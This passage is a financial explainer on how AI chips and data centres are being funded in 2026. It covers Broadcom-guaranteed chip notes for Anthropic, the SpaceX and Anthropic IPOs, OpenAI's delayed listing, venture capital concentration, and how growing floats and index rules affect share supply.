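Broadcom also depends on Anthropic for income. It expected about $115bn in AI chip revenue in its 2027 financial year, and Anthropic expected to become its largest computing customer in 2027, according to 财联社's *Anthropic上市文件披露：博通将提供最高420亿美元融资* (2026). If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would lose sales just as it had to compensate the lenders.

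### Financing the buildings that house the chips

Other lenders are paying for the data centres that will house the racks. Epoch AI counted $15.2bn of debt for five data centres that Fluidstack will rent for Anthropic, which brings the total for chips and buildings to nearly $50bn. Google supports Fluidstack's rent, much as Broadcom supports the chip notes.

A company that TeraWulf controls borrowed $3.2bn at 7.75% to build the data centre at Lake Mariner in New York state. TeraWulf has promised to finish the buildings. Once each building is ready, Fluidstack starts paying rent under a ten-year lease. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can pay the missing rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares.

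Google's support starts only when the lease does, so it doesn't protect lenders if the building is never finished. Delays could also affect the chip notes, because Anthropic's chip leases start only when the data centres are ready, according to a person 张 quoted.

### How the deal compares with Meta's Hyperion

Meta used a similar structure in 2025 for Hyperion, a giant data centre in Louisiana. Wirz reports in *Three AI Megadeals Are Breaking New Ground on Wall Street* that Blue Owl, a fund manager, invested about $3bn for 80% of a joint venture called Beignet Investor, and Meta kept 20% in return for the $1.3bn it had already spent. Beignet then sold $27bn of bonds that run until 2049, and the bond manager Pimco bought $18bn of them.

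Meta's balance sheet does not include the $27bn of debt. Meta pays rent to Beignet but can end the lease every four years, so it does not have to record the rent due up to 2049 as a long-term liability.

To get this right to leave, Meta had to promise that investors would not lose money if it left. Blue Owl would sell the data centre, repay the bondholders and then pay itself. If the sale price did not cover the bonds and Blue Owl's investment plus a modest profit, Meta would pay the difference. For example, if Beignet owed bondholders $25bn, Blue Owl was due $3.5bn and the building sold for $15bn, Meta would owe $13.5bn.

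Meta can therefore leave the building at little cost if it is worth enough to cover what investors are owed, but if it is worth much less, Meta bears most of the loss. The arrangement differs from an ordinary bond mainly in where the obligation appears in the accounts.

| | Meta's Hyperion | Anthropic's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Data centre | TPU racks |
| Majority or sole owner | Blue Owl | Atlas SP |
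| Debt | $27bn | $34.5bn |
| Interest on the main part | 6.58% | 5.75% |
| Lenders repaid by | 2049 | Five years |
| User's commitment | Can leave every four years | Five-year leases |
| Guarantor | Meta, the user | Broadcom, the supplier |
| Investors with a guarantee | Bondholders and Blue Owl | Senior lenders only |

Meta paid more to borrow through Beignet in return for the accounting treatment. When the Beignet bonds were sold, investors wanted a full percentage point more than the yield of about 5.5% on Meta's own comparable bonds, which cost Meta about $290m more a year on $27bn. 董's *标杆“芯片融资”交易* says Meta's guarantee let the Beignet bonds trade in line with Meta's own, which may have been true later but was not at the time of the sale.

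Anthropic's deal also keeps the notes off its balance sheet, because the vehicle is the borrower. Anthropic still owes the rent, which isn't counted in its loans and bonds. In its IPO filing, Anthropic lists $125.2bn of TPU lease commitments over five years and warns that a default could make a large part of its lease obligations payable at once, 财联社 reported.

Broadcom's guarantee is also not ordinary debt. One holder of Broadcom's bonds told reporters that the biggest open question was how the company would account for it. Companies can record such promises at a small fraction of the most they might have to pay, as Alphabet did with its data-centre guarantees.

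### Is the money going round in a circle?

Google owns about 14% of Anthropic, helps design the chips that Anthropic leases and supports the rent on the buildings. It is also one of Anthropic's main competitors. Critics call such arrangements circular because a supplier can help a customer raise money, the customer spends it on the supplier's products, and the sales make both companies look stronger when they next need money. Alphabet, Google's parent company, also gains from Anthropic's growth through its stake, which was worth about $135bn at the price of Anthropic's May share sale.

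The danger is that chip sales can rise for years without enough demand from AI users. Robert Leitao, a managing partner at Rothschild, described the financing as a concentrated bet that two companies could earn enough to support it.

In June, however, most of the cash for the chips came from outside banks, insurers and funds. Broadcom promised to pay only if Anthropic defaults. This differs from a deal in which a supplier gives a customer cash and books the same cash as revenue a few months later.

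In a second agreement, Broadcom agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its chips, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. The loan would be notes that can convert into Anthropic shares, and it could cover about a third of the $125.2bn of lease commitments. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the interest compounds instead of being paid in cash. At 9%, each $1bn that Anthropic borrowed would grow to $1.54bn after five years.

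If Anthropic used this money to pay rent on the June chips, the cash would pass from Broadcom to Anthropic, then to the vehicle and finally to the lenders. The lenders would be repaid, and Broadcom would hold Anthropic's debt instead. Broadcom can bring in a partner to supply the money, which would again shift some of the risk to an outside party. Anthropic did not expect to sell any of the notes before its IPO. It also warned investors of potential conflicts of interest because Broadcom is both its supplier and its lender.

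Defenders of the deals reply that real customers pay for the computing. Anthropic's revenue grew from a rate of about $9bn a year at the end of 2025 to more than $47bn by May 2026, according to Epoch AI. Chip guarantees cannot explain that growth because they do not give anyone money to buy Claude. Repaying the June notes should take about $8bn a year once all the chips are in place, or 17% of revenue at the May rate.

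The June deal accounts for only part of Anthropic's costs. Its TPU leases average $25bn a year, more than half of the May rate, before the cost of buildings, electricity, staff and chips from other suppliers. Anthropic therefore needs a lot more growth, or more outside money, to meet its commitments.

Real customers also do not prove that the business can cover its costs, because a company can attract many customers by charging less than its costs and using suppliers' credit to cover the difference. Evidence about Anthropic's cash would be more useful than revenue alone. If Anthropic pays its rent from what customers pay, after its other running costs, and leaves most of the $42bn unused, the circular explanation becomes much weaker. Punctual rent payments will be weak evidence of demand if it draws heavily on the notes while revenue is rising.

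Where the customers get their money also matters. Sales to hospitals, banks or manufacturers that renew their contracts are stronger evidence than sales to young AI companies, which may be spending investors' money. Google's funding could offer some evidence too, because Google can tie $30bn of it to revenue targets, Rijo reported. Meeting those targets would show growth, but if Anthropic missed them, it could lose funding when it needed it most.

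Lenders' terms would show whether outsiders agree with the defenders. If lenders financed a future deal at close to 5.75% without a supplier's guarantee, it would mean that they trusted Anthropic's customers to cover the rent. October's $63bn deal does not show that trust, because the lenders first in line for repayment still got Broadcom's guarantee. Blackstone committed money to the part without a guarantee, but the companies did not announce the interest rate it will earn. The defenders' case would also be stronger if other companies were willing to rent used TPUs at similar prices without help from Google or Broadcom.

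## How did SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares?

Young AI companies with large losses raised much of their money by selling shares, first privately and then on the stock exchange. SpaceX raised $86bn in its IPO in June 2026, and Anthropic raised $93.5bn in its IPO in November. OpenAI also filed for an IPO in June, but by July it was leaning towards waiting until 2027. Unlike Anthropic's senior lenders, who had a guarantee from Broadcom, its shareholders have no such protection.

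### From a private round to the stock exchange

When a private company sells new shares, it agrees on a valuation with the buyers. The valuation it announces is usually post-money, meaning it includes the new cash. Anthropic (2026) raised $65bn in May at a post-money valuation of $965bn, so the investors valued the company at $900bn before their money arrived and received 6.7% of it ($65bn divided by $965bn).

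Private investors and employees can't easily sell their shares. An IPO gives them a market to sell in, as well as raising money for the company. SpaceX went through the usual steps:

1. It filed a draft of its prospectus confidentially in April, according to Gizmodo's *SpaceX Officially Files IPO and Plans to Be Traded as ‘SPCX’*. A confidential filing lets the Securities and Exchange Commission ask for changes before competitors and investors see the accounts.
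2. It published the prospectus on 20 May. This document describes the business, its finances, the risks and the planned use of the money.
3. It began its roadshow, in which executives and bankers present the company to investors, on 4 June (SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Launch of Initial Public Offering* (2026)).
4. It confirmed the price on 11 June. Investors who received shares in the offer paid this price.
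5. Trading began on 12 June. From then on, buyers paid whatever the sellers on the exchange would accept.
6. The sale closed on 15 June, when SpaceX issued the shares and received the money.

A company can stop at any point before the sale, so a confidential filing shows only that it is preparing for an IPO.

Most of a company's shares usually stay with its founders, employees and early investors. The shares that the public can trade are called the float. A lock-up stops insiders from selling for a set period after the IPO, often 180 days, so that their shares don't all reach the market at once.

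### Why SpaceX counts as an AI company

SpaceX launches rockets and runs Starlink, a satellite internet service. In February 2026 it acquired xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok models and had bought the social network X in March 2025. The figures below come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the version of the prospectus it filed on 3 June.

| Business | Revenue, 2025 | Operating profit, 2025 | Capital expenditure, 2025 | Capital expenditure, first quarter of 2026 |
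|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity, mainly Starlink | $11.4bn | $4.4bn | $4.2bn | $1.3bn |
| Space | $4.1bn | –$0.7bn | $3.8bn | $1.1bn |
| AI, including X | $3.2bn | –$6.4bn | $12.7bn | $7.7bn |
| Total | $18.7bn | –$2.6bn | $20.7bn | $10.1bn |

AI accounted for only 17% of SpaceX's revenue in 2025 but 61% of its capital expenditure, and its share of capital expenditure rose to 76% in the first quarter of 2026. The revenue figure includes advertising and subscriptions on X, so Grok's share of revenue was less than 17%.

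SpaceX also told investors that AI made up $26.5tn, or 93%, of the $28.5tn of markets it could one day serve (Fortune, 2026). This is the company's own estimate of possible demand, so it is a much weaker reason to call SpaceX an AI company than the money it was already spending on AI.

### How much did SpaceX raise?

SpaceX sold 555,555,555 shares at $135 each, or $75bn. Its banks then used their over-allotment option in full.

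| | Shares | Before costs | After costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic offer | 555.6m | $75.0bn | $74.4bn |
| Over-allotment option | 83.3m | $11.25bn | $11.25bn |
| Total | 638.9m | $86.25bn | $85.7bn |

The two published totals, $86bn and $85.7bn, describe the same sale. The lower figure excludes about $0.55bn of bank fees and other costs. The banks took no fee on the option shares, so SpaceX kept the full $11.25bn from them.

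The 638.9m shares in SpaceX's IPO come to $86.25bn at $135 each, and the prospectus gives $85.7bn as the amount after costs. However, SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) called the $85.7bn "gross proceeds", and Reuters' *SpaceX IPO haul rises to $85.7 billion after underwriters exercise greenshoe* (2026) also used it as the total.

Either total is about three times the previous record. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, set that record in 2019 by raising $25.6bn, or $29.4bn with its over-allotment option.

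### The fixed price

Companies usually start an IPO with a price range and set the final price after hearing from investors. SpaceX instead set a price of $135 a share before its roadshow and set aside 30% of the shares for individual investors, an unusually large portion, according to Business Recorder's *Musk's SpaceX prices record $75 billion IPO at $135 a share*.

SpaceX's shares closed at $160.75 on their first day, 19% above the offer price. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, found that this matched the average first-day rise over several decades. Tully (2026), in *The $17 billion mistake hidden inside SpaceX’s blockbuster IPO*, used Ritter's figures to estimate that SpaceX could have raised another $16.7bn by selling the shares at their first-day closing price. The previous record for this shortfall in Ritter's rankings was $5.9bn, set by Visa in 2008.

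Tully called this a mistake because SpaceX needed the cash for data centres. But investors set the first-day price of $160.75 by trading only some of the shares, and might not have bought all 638.9m at that price. By 4 August the shares had fallen to $125.33, less than SpaceX had sold them for eight weeks earlier.

### What the $1.77tn valuation means

SpaceX had 13.08bn shares after the basic offer, which were worth $1.77tn at $135 each. That was about 95 times its revenue for 2025.

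The count includes 1.3bn restricted shares that Musk can vote but will fully own only if SpaceX meets very ambitious targets. The targets for 1bn of those shares include a colony of at least a million people on Mars. Without the restricted shares, the valuation would have been $1.59tn. The count leaves out about 645m shares that SpaceX may have to issue for employees' options and stock awards.

New investors supplied more than half of all the money SpaceX had ever raised by selling shares, and received 4.9% of the company. Earlier shareholders had paid an average of $6.48 a share. Musk kept about 82% of the votes because most of his shares carry ten votes each. The voting figures in the prospectus imply that he owned about 46% of the shares, not 82% as Business Recorder reported.

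### Had SpaceX already promised most of the money to others?

SpaceX planned to spend the IPO money on AI computing, rockets, launch sites and satellites, and to use anything left over for general corporate purposes. It did not assign an amount to any of these.

Two weeks before the IPO, *SpaceX's $80 billion IPO has a catch* (Tully, 2026) reported that SpaceX had already promised 78% of the expected $80bn to others. David Trainer of New Constructs, a research firm, had counted $62.8bn of commitments, which left less than $18bn for AI. *SpaceX reveals its share price and record valuation* (Roytburg, 2026) repeated that figure. After the IPO, Tully put the commitments at $62.6bn of the $86bn raised, which left $23bn.

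The prospectus lists large commitments, but the main ones add up to about half as much:

| Commitment | Cash | When SpaceX has to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge loan | $20bn | Within six months of the IPO |
| EchoStar's radio spectrum licences | up to $8.5bn | When the purchase closes, which SpaceX assumed would be in November 2027 |
| Interest on EchoStar's debt | $2.1bn | 2026 and 2027 |
| Total | $30.6bn | |

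A bridge loan is a short-term loan that a company expects to replace with longer-term funding. SpaceX took out its $20bn bridge loan in March and used it to pay off $17.5bn of more expensive debt at X and xAI, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX used a $20 billion bridge loan to slash Musk's debt costs*. Part of the IPO money could therefore go towards Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter, which left Twitter with about $12.5bn of debt.

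Subtracting $30.6bn from the $85.7bn that SpaceX received leaves about $55bn, three times the amount in Fortune's first report.

Tully did not break down the $62.8bn. Trainer may have counted the bridge loan, the full $19.6bn price of EchoStar's licences and $20bn of deals with Valor Equity Partners, which together come to about $60bn. If so, the total is misleading. SpaceX is paying EchoStar $11.1bn of the price in shares, which uses no cash, and the Valor deals involve leasing AI chips, so paying Valor is itself spending on AI.

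The Valor deals raise a different concern because Antonio Gracias, who runs Valor, is a SpaceX director and a friend of Musk. Willens, an expert quoted by Fortune (2026), said that if SpaceX was paying more than the market price, the rent could work as a "disguised dividend" to Gracias. SpaceX would then be getting less computing for some of its AI spending than it would at market prices.

Less than two weeks after the IPO, SpaceX planned to sell at least $20bn of bonds, mostly to repay the bridge loan, according to Axios' *After $86 billion IPO, SpaceX to borrow $20 billion* (2026). The bonds would leave SpaceX with the same amount of debt but more time to repay it, and would free the IPO cash for other uses. SpaceX told bond investors that it had $100.8bn of cash and similar assets on 19 June.

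SpaceX's AI spending soon exceeded the amount supposedly available. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's capital expenditure was $18.4bn in the second quarter, including $15.8bn for AI, and that its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, expected similar capital expenditure in each of the next two quarters. If AI's share stayed the same, SpaceX would spend about $32bn on it in the second half of the year.

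Tully's broader warning that SpaceX would need more money is more convincing. Johnsen's forecast implies capital expenditure of about $65bn in 2026, while SpaceX's operations generated only $6.8bn of cash in 2025. If SpaceX spent $18.4bn a quarter, $100.8bn would last less than a year and a half. Cash from Starlink would extend that period, and the payments to EchoStar would shorten it.

### A lock-up that ends in stages

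Most lock-ups end for all insiders on the same day. SpaceX's lock-up ends in stages, as Roytburg described:

- Insiders could sell up to 20% of their locked shares after SpaceX published its first quarterly results as a public company.
- They could sell another 10% if the share price was at least 30% above the offer price, or $175.50.
- They can sell the rest in later stages.
- Musk can't sell for 366 days, until June 2027.

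SpaceX also reserved up to 5% of the IPO for employees and people its executives chose. Buyers of these shares had no lock-up.

The first stage was due on 6 August, two days after the results. The share price was well below $175.50 by then, so the extra 10% stayed locked. Brown (2026), in *SpaceX shares priced at $135 in June's record-breaking IPO*, reported that analysts expected about 20% of all SpaceX shares to become tradable, more than quadrupling the float. That is probably too high, because Musk's shares were still locked and the other insiders owned about 6.5bn shares. Releasing a fifth of those, or 1.3bn, would roughly triple the float of 0.64bn.

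Nicolas Owens, an analyst at Morningstar, expected insiders to sell most of the shares they could, because they had held the shares for years and paid little for them. At $117 a share, someone who had paid the average price of $6.48 still had 18 times their money. He also thought the price might have fallen before August because investors expected these sales.

The end of a lock-up creates no new shares and raises no money for SpaceX. Each investor still owns the same percentage of the company, although Owens called the effect dilution. The risk is that many shareholders will sell at once and push the price down.

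### Why the share price rose and fell

| Date in 2026 | SpaceX share price | Compared with $135 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June, first close | $160.75 | +19% |
| 18 June, close | $185.00 | +37% |
| June peak, according to Fortune | $211 | +56% |
| 4 August, close before the results | $125.33 | –7% |

Brown put the June peak above $225, perhaps because he used the highest price during a day and Fortune used a closing price.

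SpaceX's small float, meaning the shares that the public could trade, probably made these swings larger. On 22 June the shares fell more than 16%, which cut SpaceX's market value by about $400bn. The float accounted for only about $20bn of that. A fairly small amount of buying or selling could therefore change the company's value by hundreds of billions of dollars.

On 4 August SpaceX reported that its revenue had grown 92% from a year earlier, to $7.81bn, above the $6.93bn analysts had expected. The shares still fell more than 8% in after-hours trading, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026), and Barchart later reported a fall of 12%.

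AI spending is the more likely reason for that fall. Investors had known the lock-up terms since June, but the second-quarter spending was new information. It amounted to $73.5bn a year, while analysts had expected $48.7bn.

A lower share price also means SpaceX has to issue more shares to pay for acquisitions. On 16 June it agreed to buy Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, for $60bn of new shares. The number of shares depends on the price just before the purchase closes. SpaceX would issue 324m shares at $185 but 513m at $117. The larger number would dilute other shareholders by nearly 4%.

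For the EchoStar purchase, by contrast, SpaceX fixed the number of shares in advance. It promised EchoStar about 262m shares at an agreed value of $42.40 each, or $11.1bn in total. At the IPO price they were worth $35.3bn, so SpaceX's other shareholders will give up far more than $11.1bn unless the share price falls a long way.

### Anthropic's IPO in November

Anthropic filed confidentially for an IPO on 1 June, four days after it announced its $65bn private round. According to a July report, Anthropic expected to list in October at the earliest.

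Anthropic priced its IPO on 18 November. Strong demand let it sell 980m shares instead of the 825m it had first planned, at $83 each, above its suggested range of $70 to $78, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). Its banks then bought all 147m shares in their over-allotment option.

| | Shares | Value at $83 | Anthropic's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic offer | 980m | $81.3bn | $79.4bn |
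| Over-allotment option | 147m | $12.2bn | $12.2bn |
| Whole IPO | 1,127m | $93.5bn | $91.6bn |
| Private placement | 313m | $26.0bn | $26.0bn |
| Total | 1,440m | $119.5bn | $117.6bn |

Oreskovic's figure of $79.4bn for the basic offer excludes the $2.0bn that went to existing shareholders, who sold 23.6m of the 980m shares. At $83 each, all 980m shares come to $81.3bn. All of Anthropic's amounts are before bank fees.

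Anthropic's IPO raised about $7bn more than SpaceX's, so SpaceX held the record for the largest IPO for only five months. SpaceX had the higher valuation, at $1.77tn compared with Anthropic's $1.5tn.

| | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $135, fixed before the roadshow | $83, above the first range |
| Public offer, with the banks' options | $86.25bn | $93.5bn |
| Valuation at the offer price | $1.77tn | $1.5tn |
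| Part of the company sold to the public | 4.9% | about 6% |

AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought non-voting shares in the private placement at the same price the public paid. Most of these companies make chips or memory for AI data centres, and Google and Microsoft also rent out computing, so they may earn some of their money back in sales.

This makes the $26bn placement weaker evidence of Anthropic's value than the public offer. But the placement was only 22% of what Anthropic raised. The other $93.5bn came from investors in the public offer, most of whom don't sell chips.

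The $117.6bn is slightly less than Anthropic's $125.2bn of five-year TPU lease commitments.

### How much did the investors in May's round gain?

Anthropic's valuation rose 55%, from $965bn in May to $1.5tn in November. The May investors gained less, because the later valuation includes the $117.6bn that Anthropic raised in November. Without that money, the company was worth about $1.38tn, 43% more than in May. If Anthropic issued shares between the two sales, for example to employees or holders of its convertible notes, the gain per share was even smaller.

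The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. By 20 November the banks had used their whole over-allotment option, which suggests the price had stayed above $83.

### OpenAI's funding and delayed IPO

OpenAI raised more private money in 2026 than Anthropic or xAI. Rothschild & Co's *Growth Equity Update* (2026), a report on private investment, counted $132bn between January and the end of May. The Wall Street Journal's June article gave a figure of "more than $100bn", which is consistent with that count.

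These totals can include money that investors have promised but not yet paid. Amazon, for example, planned to invest up to $50bn in OpenAI. OpenAI may therefore have had much less than $132bn available to spend in June.

OpenAI had filed IPO documents with the Securities and Exchange Commission by 11 June and was expected to go public later in the year, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026). Reports of a delay came within about two weeks. Wallstreetcn reported on 27 June that shares in SoftBank, which had about $65bn at stake in OpenAI, had fallen 13% on the news.

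On 22 July 鲍 reported that OpenAI was leaning towards an IPO in 2027 and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted a valuation of $1tn. Investors had become less willing to buy large technology IPOs after SpaceX's shares fell. OpenAI had still not listed by 18 November, when Oreskovic described Anthropic as the first company focused on advanced AI models to go public.

Waiting could get OpenAI a better price, and its private funding gives it some time. But waiting leaves OpenAI dependent on private investors while Anthropic can sell more shares publicly. Anthropic's IPO weakened the argument for waiting, since investors paid more than Anthropic first asked, at a valuation 50% higher than Altman's target.

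The delay also matters to Oracle's lenders, who depend partly on OpenAI's ability to keep raising money.

### How much venture capital went to three companies?

Venture capital funds buy stakes in young private companies and accept that many will fail. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI received more than two-thirds of all US venture funding in the first five months of 2026, according to Rothschild & Co.

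| US venture funding | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $22.6bn | $77.5bn | $240bn |
| All other companies | $87bn | $157bn | $112bn |
| Total | $110bn | $234bn | $352bn |
| Part that went to the three | 21% | 33% | 68% |

The 2026 figure consists of $132bn for OpenAI, $85bn for Anthropic and $23bn for xAI. It may be slightly low, because Rothschild & Co listed Anthropic's latest round as $50bn, while Anthropic announced $65bn. Adding the $15bn difference would raise the three companies' share of the total only to about 69%.

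Start-ups other than these three still raised $112bn in five months, a faster pace than in 2025, but the money was unevenly spread. PitchBook, a data company, found that almost half of the 857 private US companies that investors had valued at $1bn or more had raised nothing in the past three years. It estimated that about 220 of them were now worth less than $1bn.

Rothschild & Co expected private funding to fall once the three companies went public, because few others could use so much money. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, raised $16bn in February, and Project Prometheus, an AI company that Jeff Bezos founded, raised $10bn in April. Their combined $26bn is less than a fifth of what OpenAI raised in five months.

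## Could the stock market absorb so many new shares?

*AI Pushes Markets into Uncharted Territory* (Weber and Renbarger, 5 June 2026) estimated that SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet would seek about $300bn from the stock market within six months to a year. The IPOs of SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic would bring companies together worth almost $4tn onto US exchanges, according to *AI’s mega stock deals raise specter of more shares than buyers* (Wittenstein and Ren, 2026). Some investors feared there would be too few buyers and that share prices would fall across the market.

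Investors bought the shares offered in the large sales, but some soon lost money. Insiders at SpaceX and Anthropic still held many shares they could sell later.

### Why new shares could lower other prices

Suppose investment funds receive $50bn of new savings in a month and companies sell $150bn of new shares. The funds need another $100bn to buy them all. If they take it from cash or bonds, share prices need not fall. If they try to sell other shares, they mostly sell to one another, which raises no cash for the funds as a group. Prices then fall until someone is willing to move money into shares from elsewhere.

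The effect on share prices also depends on who is selling. A company that sells new shares spends the cash on servers, and some of it becomes revenue for chipmakers and builders. An employee or early investor who sells existing shares may reinvest the cash directly in other shares, which offsets part of the pressure on prices.

Companies around the world sold $211bn of shares in the first quarter of 2026, the most for a first quarter since 2021, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Mega IPOs set to test U.S. market depth despite volatility*. Four companies now wanted to sell considerably more than that. Although $300bn is less than 1% of the US stock market, which is worth tens of trillions of dollars, the usual volume of share sales is a better comparison because most shareholders are not looking for something new to buy.

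Shares in AI suppliers were at particular risk of being sold if OpenAI and Anthropic went public. Investors could not yet buy either company on an exchange, so many had bought shares in companies that worked with them. A group of OpenAI-linked shares tracked by Bloomberg had risen 33% in 2026 by early June, compared with 7.9% for the S&P 500. Nigel Green of DeVere Group, a financial advice company, told Wittenstein and Ren that investors would probably sell many of these shares once they could own the AI companies directly.

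### The sell-off of 5 June

On Friday 5 June, the Nasdaq 100 index fell 4.8%, its worst day in more than a year. The index tracks about 100 of the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange. The Financial Times reported that day that Meta was considering a share sale of tens of billions of dollars to pay for AI infrastructure, according to trend.at's *Meta erwägt laut "FT" Kapitalerhöhung, Aktie fällt stark* (2026). Meta's shares fell 5.5%.

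Alphabet's share sale and the start of SpaceX's roadshow had come earlier that week, so the supply of new shares may have contributed to the sell-off. *Tech stocks lead market bloodbath* (Ma, 2026) describes other reasons investors had to sell. Broadcom gave a disappointing forecast on Wednesday evening, and technology shares began to fall on Thursday, before the news about Meta. On Friday morning, the government reported that employers had added 172,000 jobs in May, nearly double what forecasters expected. Investors concluded that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was more likely to raise interest rates.

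Higher interest rates reduce today's value of profits a company will earn far in the future. The yield on ten-year Treasuries rose by 5.5 basis points that day. Raising the discount rate by that much cuts the value of a profit due in 20 years by only about 1%, so interest rates alone are unlikely to explain a 4.8% fall.

Chipmakers fell the most. Their main index had its worst day since March 2020, according to Michael West Media's *Wall Street ends sharply lower as chips stocks slide* (2026). Broadcom's poor forecast could explain the drop, but so could investors selling chip shares to make room for the new companies, as Green argued they would. Some investors may simply have taken profits because chip shares had risen so fast.

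Meta fell only 0.7 percentage points more than the Nasdaq 100. The report about its share sale probably hurt Meta's stock a little, but it cannot have started a sell-off that began the day before.

### Meta's share sale in October

Meta waited until 26 October to announce a share sale. By then its free cash flow had turned negative for the first time in more than a decade, at minus $2.1bn in the third quarter (Almazora, 2026, *Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow*). It had not issued new stock since 2013 (Hoffman, 2026, *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI*).

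Meta first planned to raise up to $95bn and enlarged this to $97.5bn the next day, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta Eyes Record $97.5 Billion Equity Raise to Fund AI Expansion* (2026). The plan looks much like Alphabet's:

| Part | Amount | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Class A shares | $25bn | Investors bought in October; Meta gets the cash by 19 November 2027 |
| Mandatory convertible preferred stock | $12.5bn, plus up to $1.9bn if the banks use their option | October |
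| At-the-market programme of non-voting Class C shares | up to $60bn | From early 2027 |

Meta sold the Class A shares through a forward sale, an agreement to issue shares later at a price set now. For the October offer, affiliates of Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs supplied 40m shares that they could borrow from existing holders. Meta will later issue new shares to them and receive about $24.9bn, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026). Meta can delay adding to its share count until it needs the money, but investors had to buy all 40m shares at once.

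Investors ordered about five times as many ordinary Meta shares as were on offer, according to 金融界's *Meta(META.US)250亿美元股票发行获约5倍超额认购 拟总计筹资980亿美元加码AI* (2026). The 15 largest buyers took about 70% of the shares sold, or more than $1bn each on average, so the sale depended on a small number of very large institutions. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which all sell chips to Meta, were reportedly interested in buying up to $5bn of shares between them.

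The offer price of $625 was 2.7% below Meta's last closing price before the announcement. The shares fell as low as $621.47 on 27 October, about 3% below that close. They had fallen more in June after only a report of a possible sale, which suggests that the wider sell-off caused most of the June drop. Investors also had some warning in October, because Meta had announced the new Class C shares five days before the sale.

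### How a small float grows

SpaceX and Anthropic each sold only about 5% or 6% of their shares to the public, which limited how much investors had to buy at first. More shares become available to trade as lock-ups end.

Suppose a company has 1,000m shares worth $100 each. It sells 50m in its IPO, its founder keeps 400m, and employees and early investors hold the other 550m. Its lock-up ends in stages:

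| Time | Shares that become tradable | Float | Value of the float at $100 a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 50m | 5% | $5bn |
| After the first results | 110m | 16% | $16bn |
| A year after the IPO | 300m | 46% | $46bn |

The float grows by $41bn, but many holders will keep their shares, so other investors won't have to buy them all. Even if insiders sell only a quarter of the 410m shares they can now sell, other investors will have to pay about $10bn, twice as much as they paid in the IPO.

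Goldman Sachs found that large IPOs with floats below 10% reached an average float of about 46% a year later. In a note dated 29 May, its strategists estimated that similar growth in float at the new AI companies would add roughly $1tn to the supply of shares by 2027, Wittenstein and Ren reported.

The estimate is reasonable for SpaceX, whose float could reach about 54% even if Elon Musk sold nothing. At their offer prices, SpaceX and Anthropic were together worth about $3.3tn. If both floats grew from 5% to 46%, about $1.3tn of shares would become tradable by November 2027, even without an OpenAI IPO. But insiders will probably sell much less than that.

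### What index funds have to buy

An index fund holds shares of the companies in a stock market index in the same proportions as the index. Its managers do not judge whether a share is worth its price. When a company joins the index, the fund has to buy that company's shares, and it sells some of each of its other holdings to pay for them.

For example, a $1bn fund follows an index of two companies, A and B, whose tradable shares are worth $60bn and $40bn. Company C then joins with a float of $25bn, which later doubles to $50bn when a lock-up ends. If no share prices change and the fund receives no new money, its holdings change like this:

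| Company | Before C joins | After C joins | After C's float doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $600m | $480m | $400m |
| B | $400m | $320m | $267m |
| C | nothing | $200m | $333m |

The fund sells $200m of shares in A and B when C joins, and another $133m when C's float doubles, although nothing has changed at A or B. Rob Arnott, founder of the investment company Research Affiliates, expected this "drip, drip pressure" to continue each time the newcomers released more shares. He thought it would gradually make the new companies expensive compared with the old ones.

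From 1 May, Nasdaq made it easier for large newly listed companies to join the Nasdaq 100. A company whose total value would place it among the index's 40 largest members can now join after 15 trading days. Nasdaq checks its size on the seventh day and announces the decision on the tenth, according to the exchange's FAQ (Nasdaq, 2026). No existing member has to leave, so the index can temporarily contain more than 100 companies (Nasdaq, *Index Methodology Change Log*, 2026).

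Nasdaq also dropped its rule that at least 10% of a company's shares must be tradable. Instead, a company with a small float counts in the index at no more than three times the value of that float. Nasdaq first proposed a limit of five times, but lowered it after consulting investors (Nasdaq, 2026).

In Nasdaq's example, a company worth $1tn has a float of 6%, or $60bn. It counts as a $180bn company, which would have been about 1% of the Nasdaq 100 in March. If funds tracking the index hold $600bn, they have to buy about $6bn of the company's shares, a tenth of the float. With a float of 10%, the old minimum, the company would have counted at its full $1tn, and the funds would have needed about $33bn of its shares, a third of the $100bn float.

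Many individual investors still objected. *Letter Type C*, a form letter on the Securities and Exchange Commission's website, argued that the rules could force retirement savers to buy thinly traded shares before the market had settled on a price. Later swings in SpaceX's share price showed that this concern was reasonable. According to Nasdaq, professional fund managers mostly supported the change because they wanted the index to reflect the market sooner.

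On Nasdaq's figures, index funds would buy about $9bn of Anthropic's shares. They would also buy about a tenth of any shares later released from lock-ups, until the float reaches a third of the company. Other investors would have to hold the remaining nine-tenths. The funds would raise the $9bn by selling shares in the other companies in the index. The index is worth about $18tn, so the direct pressure on those companies' shares would be slight.

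**FTSE Russell**, another index provider, also changed its rules to admit the AI companies sooner, according to Wittenstein and Ren.

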